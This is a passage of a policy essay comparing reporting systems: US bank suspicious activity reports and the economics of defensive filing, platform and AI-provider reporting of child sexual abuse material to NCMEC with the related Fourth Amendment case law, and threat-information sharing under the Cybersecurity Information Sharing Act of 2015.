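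FinCEN counted 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for the calendar year, including 2.19 million from banks and credit unions. The fiscal and calendar years differ by only three months, which can hardly explain the gap, so even the total should be treated with some caution. In fiscal 2024 the ten largest filers produced about 45% of all SARs, so a change of policy at one big bank could look like a change in crime.

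The number of reports measures effort. The number of times investigators search them is weak evidence that they help, because a search takes almost no work and may find nothing. Staff at 464 agencies can search FinCEN's database and did so 2.5 million times in fiscal 2025. Federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems ran another 61 million searches.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report. It estimated that 72% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This is good evidence that investigators find the database useful, but the figure covers cash reports as well as SARs, and the survey could not measure how many reports go unread. FinCEN's own user survey is weaker evidence. About 1,400 people responded and 91% of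 them found the data valuable, but FinCEN concedes that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

The tax authority's criminal investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7% of their new investigations began with a filing, usually a SAR. Most of the time, then, they already had a suspect and used the reports to look up information. FinCEN also notes a 98% conviction rate in tax cases whose main suspect had a filing, but without a rate for similar cases that had none, this does not show that the filings made conviction more likely.

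The data are more useful for some crimes than for others. At the FBI, 47.6% of active investigations in the organised-crime drug programme were linked to a SAR or cash report, compared with 15.1% in international terrorism. Drug gangs have to move large sums, whereas the September 11 attacks cost about half a million dollars, according to a figure Takáts cites. Someone who plans a shooting alone may never make a suspicious payment.

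Banks prefer to judge SARs by how often law enforcement follows up on them. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 SARs, and at the median bank 4% of SARs drew a follow-up from law enforcement. On those figures, perhaps one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. This measure understates the value of SARs, because an agent can read one in the database without contacting the bank. FinCEN also studies reports in bulk, which would not count as a follow-up either. In August 2026, for example, it published trends from 67,540 reports of suspected human smuggling.

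A smaller FinCEN programme has much clearer results. Its Rapid Response Program tries to recover money that fraudsters have just stolen online, mostly through faked business emails. In fiscal 2025 it handled 392 referrals, with reported losses of $362.6 million. Its partners froze about half of that and returned $95.5 million. Success is easy to measure because each case starts with a known victim and a specific request, unlike a suspicion about a florist's deposits.

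The costs are also hard to measure. In the same 2020 report, GAO found that 11 banks each spent about $14,000 to $21 million on Bank Secrecy Act compliance in 2018. The smallest banks spent about 2% of operating expenses, and the largest less than 1%. These sums cover identity checks and cash reports as well as SARs, and exclude any losses to customers.

Some customers lose their accounts after a bank files a SAR on them. The SAR rule does not require this, but keeping a suspected criminal as a customer is risky, and closing the account costs the bank little. In a GAO survey published in 2018, about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk, most commonly because a SAR had been filed on the account. It is not possible to tell from the survey which of those customers were criminals. Because of the ban on disclosure, a bank cannot mention the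 SAR when a customer asks why the account was closed. Closing an account can also hinder an investigation, since an investigator may lose sight of a suspect who moves to another bank.

### How higher fines can catch fewer launderers

Banks may face a large fine for failing to report, but they usually face no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts's model shows how this imbalance can make the reports uninformative. In the model, a single bank checks its customers' transfers and learns more than it can fit on a short form, so the government sees only whether the bank filed a report. The government then decides how thoroughly to investigate, and it fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report.

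The following example applies the model's formulas to invented figures. A bank handles 1,000 transfers, and 100 of them are money laundering. Checking a transfer costs the bank $100 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Filing a report costs another $100. Suppose also that the government's best policy is to catch the same share of launderers in a group as the share of transfers in that group that are laundering. If half the transfers are laundering, it investigates enough to catch half of the launderers, and if one in ten is laundering, it catches one in ten.

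With a moderate fine, the bank checks every transfer and reports only those that look suspicious. It flags 90 of the 100 launderers and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 honest customers, so half of its 180 reports are correct. The government catches 45 of the launderers reported. The other ten launderers are among the 820 transfers that looked clean, which the government hardly looks at.

Each of those clean-looking transfers has a 10 in 820, or 1.2%, chance of being laundering, and the chance that the government would find out is also 1.2%. A bank that doesn't report them would therefore pay the fine about once in 6,724 cases. Filing a report costs $100, so silence is cheaper as long as the fine is below 6,724 times $100, or $672,400. Above that amount, the bank saves money by reporting every transfer, including those it believes are honest.

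The government then has 1,000 reports and cannot tell which transactions the bank found suspicious. Its chance of picking a launderer is again one in ten, so it catches ten, as many as it would have caught with no reports.

| Fine for a missed launderer | What the bank does | Reports | Correct reports | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $13,100 | Does not check | 0 | None | 10 |
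| About $107,500 to $672,400 | Reports what looks bad | 180 | 1 in 2 | 45 |
| Above $672,400 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 |

Between about $13,100 and $107,500, the model has no stable outcome. Part of the drop from 45 to 10 occurs because the government spends less on less promising reports. But if the government kept the same budget and spread it evenly over all 1,000 reports, it would still catch only about 21.

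The obvious remedy is a lower fine. Takáts also suggests giving banks with a good reporting record a fine-free period, and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of reporting, so the bank would report everything only if the fine exceeded about $1.34 million. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, because each extra report would still cost the bank that filed it.

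In the model, the fine should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government will be investigating harder, so a missed case is more likely to come to light and the existing fine deters banks more. If the harm rose by half in the example, the highest safe fine would fall by a third, to about $448,000. No fine works in the model if reporting is too cheap. If software cut the cost of a report to $10, any fine large enough to make the bank check its customers would also make it report them all. Section 5318 now requires the Treasury to set up automated filing for simple cases without making the reports less useful. AI providers could presumably automate their referrals even more easily.

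### Does it happen in practice?

In 2005 FinCEN feared, in a passage Takáts quotes, that banks saw more filing as "the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny", whether or not the conduct was suspicious. It called this defensive filing, the banking version of defensive reporting. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs had risen from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Money-laundering prosecutions, however, had peaked in 1999.

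These trends fit the model but do not prove it. Takáts counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so the count omits cases in which a SAR helped convict a fraudster or drug dealer of a more serious crime. Investigators also had new priorities after September 2001. The estimates that laundering had stayed roughly constant can only be approximate, because launderers hide what they do.

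*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found, by contrast, that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities took action afterwards, and that the increase was not limited to poor reports. The paper used confidential data on the number and quality of each bank's reports. It is better evidence than national trends because it compared inspected banks, before and after inspection, with others over the same period. The finding does not refute Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting until the fine gets too high, because the Italian banks may have been below that point. Inspectors who read a bank's files can also criticise bad reports, whereas a fine for missed cases penalises only the failure to report.

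A stronger objection is that the model assumes a SAR points investigators to someone worth investigating, while American tax investigators mostly start with a name and look it up. For them, an extra million weak reports may do little harm and occasionally help. Crying wolf is therefore a serious problem when someone has to read each report and decide whether to act, and a smaller one when the reports are in a searchable database. Someone clearly has to read a warning about a possible shooting. The database approach has its own drawback, because it works best when the government keeps files on many people who have done nothing wrong.

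### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators issued guidance that removed several reasons to file defensively. A bank need not file a SAR merely because a customer's cash deposits come close to $10,000; it needs some reason to suspect evasion. It also need not record why it decided against filing, or carry out a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued. When a bank has to document each decision not to file, not filing can take almost as much work as filing. The guidance therefore works a little like Takáts's fee, by making filing relatively more burdensome, but without charging anyone.

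The fines have moved in the opposite direction. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion across three cases in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank. TD Bank had left huge numbers of transactions unmonitored, and a penalty for that need not worry a bank that monitors carefully and finds nothing. But Takáts notes that regulators tend to judge a bank's systems by whether they caught what later turned out to be suspicious. If banks expect to be judged this way, they will see little difference between being fined for failing to monitor and being fined for missing something.

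The main rule has not changed. Inflation has more than halved the value of the $5,000 reporting threshold since it was set in 1996, so banks must report ever smaller transactions in real terms. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) reports that FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings, but that figure covers deregulation in general, so little can be inferred from it about SARs.

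### Canada puts an agency in between

Canadian banks report to the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre (FINTRAC), which Parliament created in 2000. They must report a transaction of any size when they have reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. The main difference from the United States is that Canadian police cannot search FINTRAC's database themselves, while American investigators can search FinCEN's.

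FINTRAC's analysts compare the reports and decide what to pass on. They must disclose information to the police when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it would be relevant to a money-laundering or terrorist-financing case. A bank's weak suspicion about a florist would probably never reach the police. The police can send FINTRAC the names of people they are investigating, which helps the analysts see what matters, but FINTRAC still decides what to disclose.

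The filter protects customers, but it may also hold back too much. A public inquiry in British Columbia, the Cullen Commission, reported in 2022 that FINTRAC had received more than 31 million reports in 2019–20 and sent police forces 2,057 packages of intelligence. These figures exaggerate the problem, because most of the reports were routine ones about large cash payments and international transfers, and one package can draw on many reports. The Commission still thought the police were getting far too little intelligence. Officers who cannot see the database cannot know what they are missing, so a clearinghouse like this needs enough analysts, regular contact with investigators, and an outside reviewer to check the reports it holds back.

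## From 1998: platforms report child sexual abuse material

American online companies also report to a clearinghouse, but a private charity, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), runs it. John and Revé Walsh and other campaigners founded NCMEC in 1984, three years after the Walshes' six-year-old son, Adam, was abducted and murdered. It opened the CyberTipline, which receives the reports, in 1998, the year Congress first required internet companies to report child sexual abuse material. AI providers now report under the same law as social networks, email services and cloud-storage firms.

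### From the company to the police

Suppose a user uploads a photograph to a chatbot, and the provider's software matches it with the hash of a known abuse image. NCMEC supplies a list of 12.1 million such hashes, which 78 companies had chosen to use by the end of 2025. (Companies also exchange warnings about suspicious accounts through a programme called Lantern.)

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, requires a company to report once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to child sex trafficking, the enticement of a child into illegal sexual activity, or crimes involving child sexual abuse material, which the statute calls child pornography. If the company sees signs that someone is only planning a crime involving such material, it may report them but doesn't have to. It is arguable whether a hash match that nobody has checked counts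 as actual knowledge, but companies often report on the match alone.

The statute lists useful details for a company to include in its report, such as the user's email address, the device's internet address, the time of the upload and the image itself, but leaves them all to the company's "sole discretion". A company could probably comply by giving only its own contact details and a brief account of what it found.

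NCMEC then tries to work out where the user is and whether a child is in immediate danger. It sends most reports about users in the United States to one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which investigates the report itself, passes it to local police or sets it aside. Federal agencies get the reports for which NCMEC cannot determine the user's location. Most reports go abroad, since 77% of those in 2025 concerned users outside the United States and 9% concerned users inside it. NCMEC can label a report as urgent or uninformative, but it must make every report available to at least one law enforcement agency, whereas Canada's FINTRAC may withhold a bank's report.

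After filing a report, a company must keep the reported material and related files for a year so that police can obtain them with a warrant. Police must treat the report as confidential, but they may share its contents with a defendant they have charged, whereas a bank customer has no such access to a SAR.

The Attorney General enforces the duty to report. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for its first failure to report and up to $1 million for each later one. For smaller companies, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000. These fines apply only when the failure is "knowing and willful", not when a company carelessly misses an image.

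The companion statute, section 2258B of the U.S. Code, *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*, bars civil claims and criminal charges against a company over its reporting or preservation duties. The exceptions include intentional misconduct, actual malice and reckless disregard of a risk of injury. A person reported by honest mistake therefore can't sue over the report, but a person reported out of spite might be able to. Most courts give banks more protection than that for SARs. The statute has no provision on searching or closing accounts, and it doesn't cover a tip to the police about a planned shooting. A similar reporting duty for violent threats would require new legislation.

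### What the REPORT Act changed

Much of this dates from May 2024, when the U.S. Congress passed the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (REPORT Act). It added trafficking and enticement to the crimes that companies must report, and raised the maximum fines, which had been $150,000 for a first failure to report and $300,000 for a later one. It also extended the preservation period, which had been 90 days and had often run out before the police asked for the evidence. The act protected victims from legal action for reporting images of themselves, and gave similar protection to their parents and to the contractors that store files for NCMEC.

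Speaking for NCMEC, Shehan told a Senate subcommittee that online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025 (*Testimony of Staca Shehan*, 2026). Companies had evidently left a great deal of trafficking unreported while reporting was voluntary, since trafficking itself surely did not grow twelvefold in two years. Shehan reasonably calls the new figure more realistic.

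But the new duty also brought in many weak reports. NCMEC received about 1.4 million reports of enticement in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), which summarises a letter from NCMEC, attributes nearly 1.2 million enticement and trafficking reports to Meta alone. NCMEC found "consistency and quality issues" with Meta's reports, and police could not pursue many of them. Other companies' total reports fell after the law changed. Axios' *Blackburn presses Big Tech on REPORT Act compliance* (2025) describes letters in which Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Microsoft, Google, Discord and X to explain the drop.

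### Canada and Britain

Canada's 2011 law sends reports to two recipients. If someone tells an internet company about a web address where abuse material may be publicly available, the company must pass the address to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity. If the company has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has used its service for a crime involving such material, it must notify the police. Parliament originally set the preservation period at only 21 days. As in the United States, the law does not require companies to search for abuse material.

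Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 provides for platforms to report to the National Crime Agency, a public body. It also lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a platform to use approved technology to look for abuse material. If an American law required such searches, it could cause the resulting prosecutions to fail.

### Why Congress has not ordered companies to search

If Congress ordered companies to scan every account, a court might treat the scans as government searches without a warrant. Courts usually exclude evidence from such searches at trial, along with whatever the police found because of it. A mandate to search could therefore let guilty people go free, including some whom companies now catch through voluntary scans.

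Section 2258A avoids this by stating that providers have no duty to search, which mattered in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022). Carsten Rosenow had used Yahoo and Facebook to arrange the sexual abuse of children in the Philippines. Both companies searched his accounts and reported him, and he argued that federal law had made them government agents. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed, remarking that mandated reporting differs from mandated searching. The law did not require the companies to search, and they had their own business reasons for keeping such users out.

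Apple's record suggests that companies have this freedom in practice, even if never looking would risk public outrage. Apple dropped a plan to scan its customers' iCloud photos in 2022, and filed 267 reports in 2023, when the CyberTipline received 36 million.

NCMEC's own position is more awkward. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email from Walter Ackerman. AOL forwarded the email without opening it, and an NCMEC analyst opened it and looked at all four. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a government body or agent, because Congress had given it special duties and powers in law enforcement, and that its analyst had searched further than AOL. (Ackerman still lost in the end, because the courts found that NCMEC had acted in good faith.)

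A government agent that tells companies what to look for may turn them into government agents too. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, NCMEC has therefore been reluctant to put its advice on good reporting in writing. New staff at a platform have to learn from other companies, even though NCMEC sees more reports than anyone and knows best which details the police need. Congress eased the problem slightly in 2024 with the REPORT Act, which allowed NCMEC to publish guidelines on the signs of trafficking and enticement. NCMEC published them later that year.

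### What police may open without a warrant

Under the private search doctrine, the police may generally repeat a private person's search without a warrant but may not go beyond it. In the Supreme Court's main case on the doctrine, *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees had opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. The Court held that federal agents didn't need a warrant to look at what the employees had already seen.

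If an employee of an online company looks at a user's picture and then reports it, the police may look at the same picture. The courts disagree about pictures that only software has examined. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images in Luke Wilson's email with images that its employees had already seen and classified. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened Wilson's copies. An investigator in San Diego opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to apply for one. The Ninth Circuit excluded the evidence because the investigator learned more by looking than Google had told him, and because the images Google's employees had seen did not come from Wilson's email. A California court had already approved the same search in a separate state prosecution of Wilson.

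The Fifth and Sixth Circuits take the opposite view. They reason that a hash match makes it practically certain what a file shows, so an officer who opens it learns nothing important that the company didn't already know. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, sided with the Ninth. But it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had reasonably believed that they needed no warrant.

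The disagreement slows investigations everywhere, because cautious officers get a warrant whatever their local court has said. NCMEC no longer opens a file unless the company indicates that an employee viewed it or that it was public, and companies often leave that part of the form blank. Nobody can then tell how serious the image is until a judge signs a warrant. Companies could avoid the delay by having employees look at every file, but that would take many staff and expose them to horrible material.

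This problem is even harder for AI providers when a classifier flags an image that nobody has catalogued, because a hash match at least means that someone once looked at an image like it. For text, the doctrine suggests that police may read the messages a misuse team read before making its referral, but need a warrant for the rest of the account.

### How useful the reports are

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year, down from 36.2 million in 2023. The drop is weak evidence that abuse fell, partly because NCMEC now lets companies combine their reports about a single viral image. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns against treating the figures as counts of abused children or police investigations.

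The share of reports that police can act on is hard to determine. NCMEC put it at 49% for 2022. The rest contained too little information or concerned viral images that others had reported many times. In 2023 the American task forces received 908,762 reports, and NCMEC considered 74% of those actionable, meaning that they contained enough detail for police to start work, though they might still lead nowhere. NCMEC's 2025 figures don't give a simple percentage, because the 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million "informational" reports add up to more than the total it received.

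The best study of what happens next is *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff at platforms and NCMEC. It cites two estimates of the share of task-force reports that lead to an arrest, 5% and 7.6%. An officer in one state estimated that 3.8% of its reports in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to contact with a child who was being sexually blackmailed. These are rough figures from a few people, but if the last is close to right, the system does a great deal of good. Among the banks surveyed in 2018, a similar share of SARs, about 4%, led to any follow-up at all from law enforcement.

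The reports can also lead to an arrest very quickly. In February 2026 NCMEC received apparently new pictures of an infant boy being abused. Data embedded in the files pointed to a possible address in Louisiana, and police there identified the boy and arrested a suspect within five hours of the referral, according to Shehan.

Grossman and colleagues conclude that the number of reports is a smaller problem than the difficulty of sorting them. An officer may have two reports, each about a user who uploaded one illegal image. Investigation of the first finds nothing more, while the second would lead to someone who is abusing a child, and neither report contains anything to show which is which. The interviews suggest several reasons:

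- Companies leave fields of the form empty or fill them in wrongly, sometimes because executives won't spare engineers to set up the system properly.
- Some illegal images circulate as jokes or in outrage, and companies often forget to tick the box that marks them as memes.
- NCMEC loses technical staff to technology companies that pay more, so it has been slow to build software that links reports about the same person.
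- Officers may need several warrants or subpoenas before they know who the suspect is.

Interviews are good for discovering such problems, but they can't establish how much each one matters. Better forms would also do little for a police force that already has more good leads than it can follow. Meta made roughly this point in its own defence when it told the Senate that police in many countries can receive reports faster than they can assess them.

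### A father's photographs

Platforms can report innocent people. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse wanted pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to his Google account, where a classifier flagged them as possible abuse. Google closed the account and reported him, Kashmir Hill wrote in the New York Times in 2022.

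The police obtained warrants for his searches, messages, photographs and location history, and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator could not reach him to tell him, because Google had also cut off his email and phone number. He sent Google the police report that cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

The police did their part properly, although they searched through the man's private life. The lasting harm came from Google, which applied its own penalty and had no duty to reconsider when the police found nothing. Google also had people check the photographs, but these reviewers, who did not know about the nurse, saw no rash or redness, according to the company.

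### What the AI providers' figures measure

The number of reports from OpenAI has grown very fast. The figures for 2024 come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), an excerpt from a WIRED article, and the later figures come from OpenAI.

| First half of | Reports | Pieces of content | Content per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
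| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Reports rose 79-fold between the first two periods, but pieces of content rose only 23-fold. Much of the increase in reports thus reflects a drop from several files per report to about one. Over the following year both figures rose by 69%, so a change in files per report does not explain that growth.

OpenAI told WIRED that it had expanded its capacity to review cases in late 2024, and that more of its products had begun to accept images while its user numbers grew. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled in the year to August 2025, which can't by itself explain a 23-fold rise. Most of the rest probably came from image uploads and better detection. Abuse may also have increased, but these figures can't show whether it did.

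The figures also don't show how many people OpenAI reported. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or the same image, and that it counts the follow-up reports it sends when it has more information about very serious cases. It reports requests as well as uploads, so the total can count a man who uploads an old photograph the same way as one who asks ChatGPT to make a new one, a difference that would matter to police. For the same reasons, Anthropic's much lower figure, 15,079 in the first half of 2026, doesn't show that Claude's users are better behaved.

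NCMEC tries to separate these cases. According to its *Generative AI (GAI)*, NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI in 2025. Over 145,000 concerned users who had used AI to alter or otherwise engage with an abuse file without a written prompt, and over 30,000 concerned attempts to create new material from an uploaded file and a prompt. Only about 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. In another 133,000, the reporting company had not given enough information for NCMEC to tell how AI was involved.

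The small number of confirmed AI images is probably an undercount. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that reported them had marked just over 11,000. A police officer who doesn't know whether a picture is synthetic may spend weeks looking for a child who doesn't exist, or dismiss a real child as synthetic.

Some AI providers also sent reports that police could hardly use. More than 90% of those from X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, originally had too little information about the user. After NCMEC raised this with X Corp., which runs the social network X, X.AI resent them all with more detail. Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, was on NCMEC's 2025 list of companies whose reports mostly lacked a location.

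### A million reports from Amazon

Most of the 1.5 million AI-related reports came from Amazon's scans of its training data and did not concern users. Amazon collects images and videos from the public web to train its AI models, and scans them for known abuse material before using them. In 2025 these scans produced 1,098,047 reports. NCMEC found that none contained anything police could act on. A representative of Amazon's AI business told NCMEC that the company had designed its systems not to keep information about the content or any user connected with it.

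Amazon (2026) later had people check the files. It told the Senate that 99.6% of the reports were false positives and 4,376 were real. It withdrew the 1,093,671 false reports, which had made up about 5% of everything the CyberTipline received that year. The real reports were still useful because Amazon could eventually supply web addresses for many of them and NCMEC could ask the sites to remove the images, though the addresses would have been far more useful at the start.

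The false reports misled the public as well. The CyberTipline's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and Amazon had ticked it. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick this box for different reasons, such as a synthetic image, a written request or an old photograph in training data. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet, and cited 485,000 AI-related reports from the first half of the year. Amazon filed about 380,000 of those, none of which involved AI-generated material. The correct explanation did not appear until January 2026.

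Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. Amazon could have explained its reports in two or three sentences, and NCMEC could have designed a clearer form or asked harder questions when Amazon's daily average jumped from 84 to over 2,000. NCMEC replied that it was modernising the system but that companies decide what to tell it. It also said it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

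Amazon had set its software to flag doubtful matches because it was afraid of missing something. Legal penalties don't explain this defensive reporting very well, since a company that accidentally overlooks an image does not violate section 2258A. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* gives more weight to both reputation and criminal penalties. Automation matters at least as much. In Takáts's model of bank reporting, fines of any size fail to produce informative reports once a report costs almost nothing to file, and Amazon's software could file thousands a day without human review.

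Amazon's error rate also casts doubt on court rulings that allow police to open a file because of a hash match. Some matching systems look for similar files as well as identical ones, and the operator chooses how similar they must be. A strict setting may make a match nearly certain to be correct, but an officer who opened a file reported under Amazon's setting would almost always have seen something legal.

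Public pressure led companies to improve their reports, which the statute had not done. Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into Amazon, X.AI, Meta and five other companies in April 2026. By August, according to the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), people at Amazon were checking matches from the web before reporting them, and X.AI was including the prompts that users had typed. The committee is not a neutral judge of its chairman's inquiry, but NCMEC confirmed that the reports had become more useful. They may not stay that way, because section 2258A still lets the companies decide what to include.

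### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's blueprint for changing these arrangements, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), addresses many of the same faults. It recommends that each report state who did what, where and when, include the prompt, and indicate whether the material is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated, or of unknown origin. It also recommends that reports about grooming include enough of the conversation to make its meaning clear, and that companies combine files from the same user or incident into one report.

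These ideas are sensible, and most need no new law. OpenAI's figures suggest that it had made little progress on the last one, since it was still filing about one report per piece of content in the first half of 2026.

The blueprint also recommends that a person review what AI systems flag before the company reports it. This would have stopped nearly all of Amazon's false reports, and under the private search doctrine it would let police open more files without a warrant. But the San Francisco case shows that a reviewer who sees only the picture can still misjudge it. Review would also slow down urgent cases unless the company had reviewers available at all hours. A reasonable compromise might be to report strict matches with known images immediately and require review for everything else, though some courts would still require police to get a warrant before opening the unreviewed files.

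Two other proposals would change the criminal law and the liability shield. OpenAI wants states to make clear that trying to create abuse material is a crime even if the model refuses. This would let police act against someone who spends weeks looking for a way around the safeguards. It would also make the user's intention the main question, and intention is harder to judge from a few typed sentences than from a photograph. Providers would presumably send more reports about text, where mistakes are easier to make.

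OpenAI's proposed safe harbour would protect companies that search for abuse, preserve evidence or test their own models in good faith. Testing is legally risky because someone who checks whether a model will produce illegal images may commit a crime if it does. The safe harbour would not cover negligent conduct, so it is stricter than section 2258B, which shields a company even when it reports someone carelessly. The father in San Francisco could not have sued Google over a careless report, but under OpenAI's version he could have argued that the search itself was negligent.

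## From 2015: companies share threat information with each other and with government

A ban has no effect outside the company that imposes it, so the extortionist in the invented case can move to a competitor that knows nothing about him. Some people don't even change companies. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, had a second ChatGPT account. Referrals to the police do little to prevent this, because providers refer only a tiny share of the people they ban, and the police may have good reasons not to tell other companies whom they are investigating.

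The new provider needs a warning from the old one. Banks can exchange such warnings about money laundering under section 314(b), and since 2015 any American company has been able to exchange warnings about cyberattacks.

### What companies may share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the federal government. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2024) defines these as information "necessary to describe or identify" such things as a security flaw, a way to exploit one, a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, or the harm an attack has done.

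The threat must be an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the system or its data. The extortion case fits, so the provider could tell its competitors how the programs get into a network. The school case doesn't fit because the planned attack is on people. A romance scam whose victim sends the money willingly doesn't fit either, and neither does a question about growing a pathogen.

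The definition also leaves out any action that only breaks "a consumer term of service". AI providers ban many people for such violations. For example, Anthropic closes accounts in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, and the Act gives it no permission to share those users' names.

Where the Act does apply, companies may share indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law". On its face, this overrides the Stored Communications Act's general ban on disclosing messages, even when there is no emergency. The provider would still need to show that any messages it shared were necessary to describe the threat.

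Under the U.S. Code, before a company shares threat information, it must remove anything it knows at the time to be personal information not directly related to the threat. It can do this by reviewing the material or by using software. The company can leave in the email address the extortionist uses to send his demands, but it must remove anything he told the chatbot about his divorce.

### What protects the company and what limits the government

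A court must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator if the company followed the Act. A company that sends an indicator to the federal government normally has this protection only if it uses a channel that the Department of Homeland Security runs.

The U.S. Code provides that the 2015 Act creates no duty to share a threat indicator, or to warn anyone or act after receiving one, and that nobody becomes liable under the Act for not participating. Federal agencies may not use it to demand information, or make a contract depend on whether a company supplies any. A bank, by contrast, can face a large fine for failing to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Companies therefore have almost no reason to share weak cases under the Act just to protect themselves, but they also have little reason to share anything beyond self-interest and goodwill.

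The ban on government demands would probably also help rebut a defendant's claim that an AI provider had searched his chats as an agent of the state. The provider could point out that the Act did not require it to do anything.

Federal agencies may use the information they receive only for purposes listed in the U.S. Code. They may use it to protect computer systems and to find the source of a threat. They may also use it against specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, including terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and against serious threats to children. Prosecutors may use it for crimes that arise from those threats, and for fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The list doesn't include ordinary drug or tax offences.

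So the Act covers only a narrow class of information, but the government can use that information for a wider range of purposes. If a provider shares a message because it describes a break-in, and the same message contains a threat to kill someone, the police can act on the threat. If the message contained only the threat, the Act would not cover sharing it.

The government may not use shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, though it may use them to inform new cybersecurity rules. It must also withhold them from people who file freedom-of-information requests. Both rules should reassure a provider whose warning would reveal that its own product helped an attacker, but neither would help if the provider's own conduct had been illegal.

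### A law that keeps expiring

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*, Congress revived it on November 12 in the bill that reopened the federal government. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) reports that it expired again on January 30, 2026, and that the president signed another renewal four days later. That renewal applied retroactively from the first expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, so the Act covered companies that had kept sharing during the lapses.

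A stopgap funding bill then moved the Act's next expiry from September 30 to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). That date still stood in late November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). In early December 2026, the Act is therefore still in force but due to expire in a few days.

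Almost nobody in this dispute objects to the Act itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a long renewal has support from both parties, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, is blocking it. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Some of his objections are to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the initials CISA with the Act but was created in 2018 and has no direct link to it, according to The Record. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill. An earlier Senate draft of that bill contained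 no extension.

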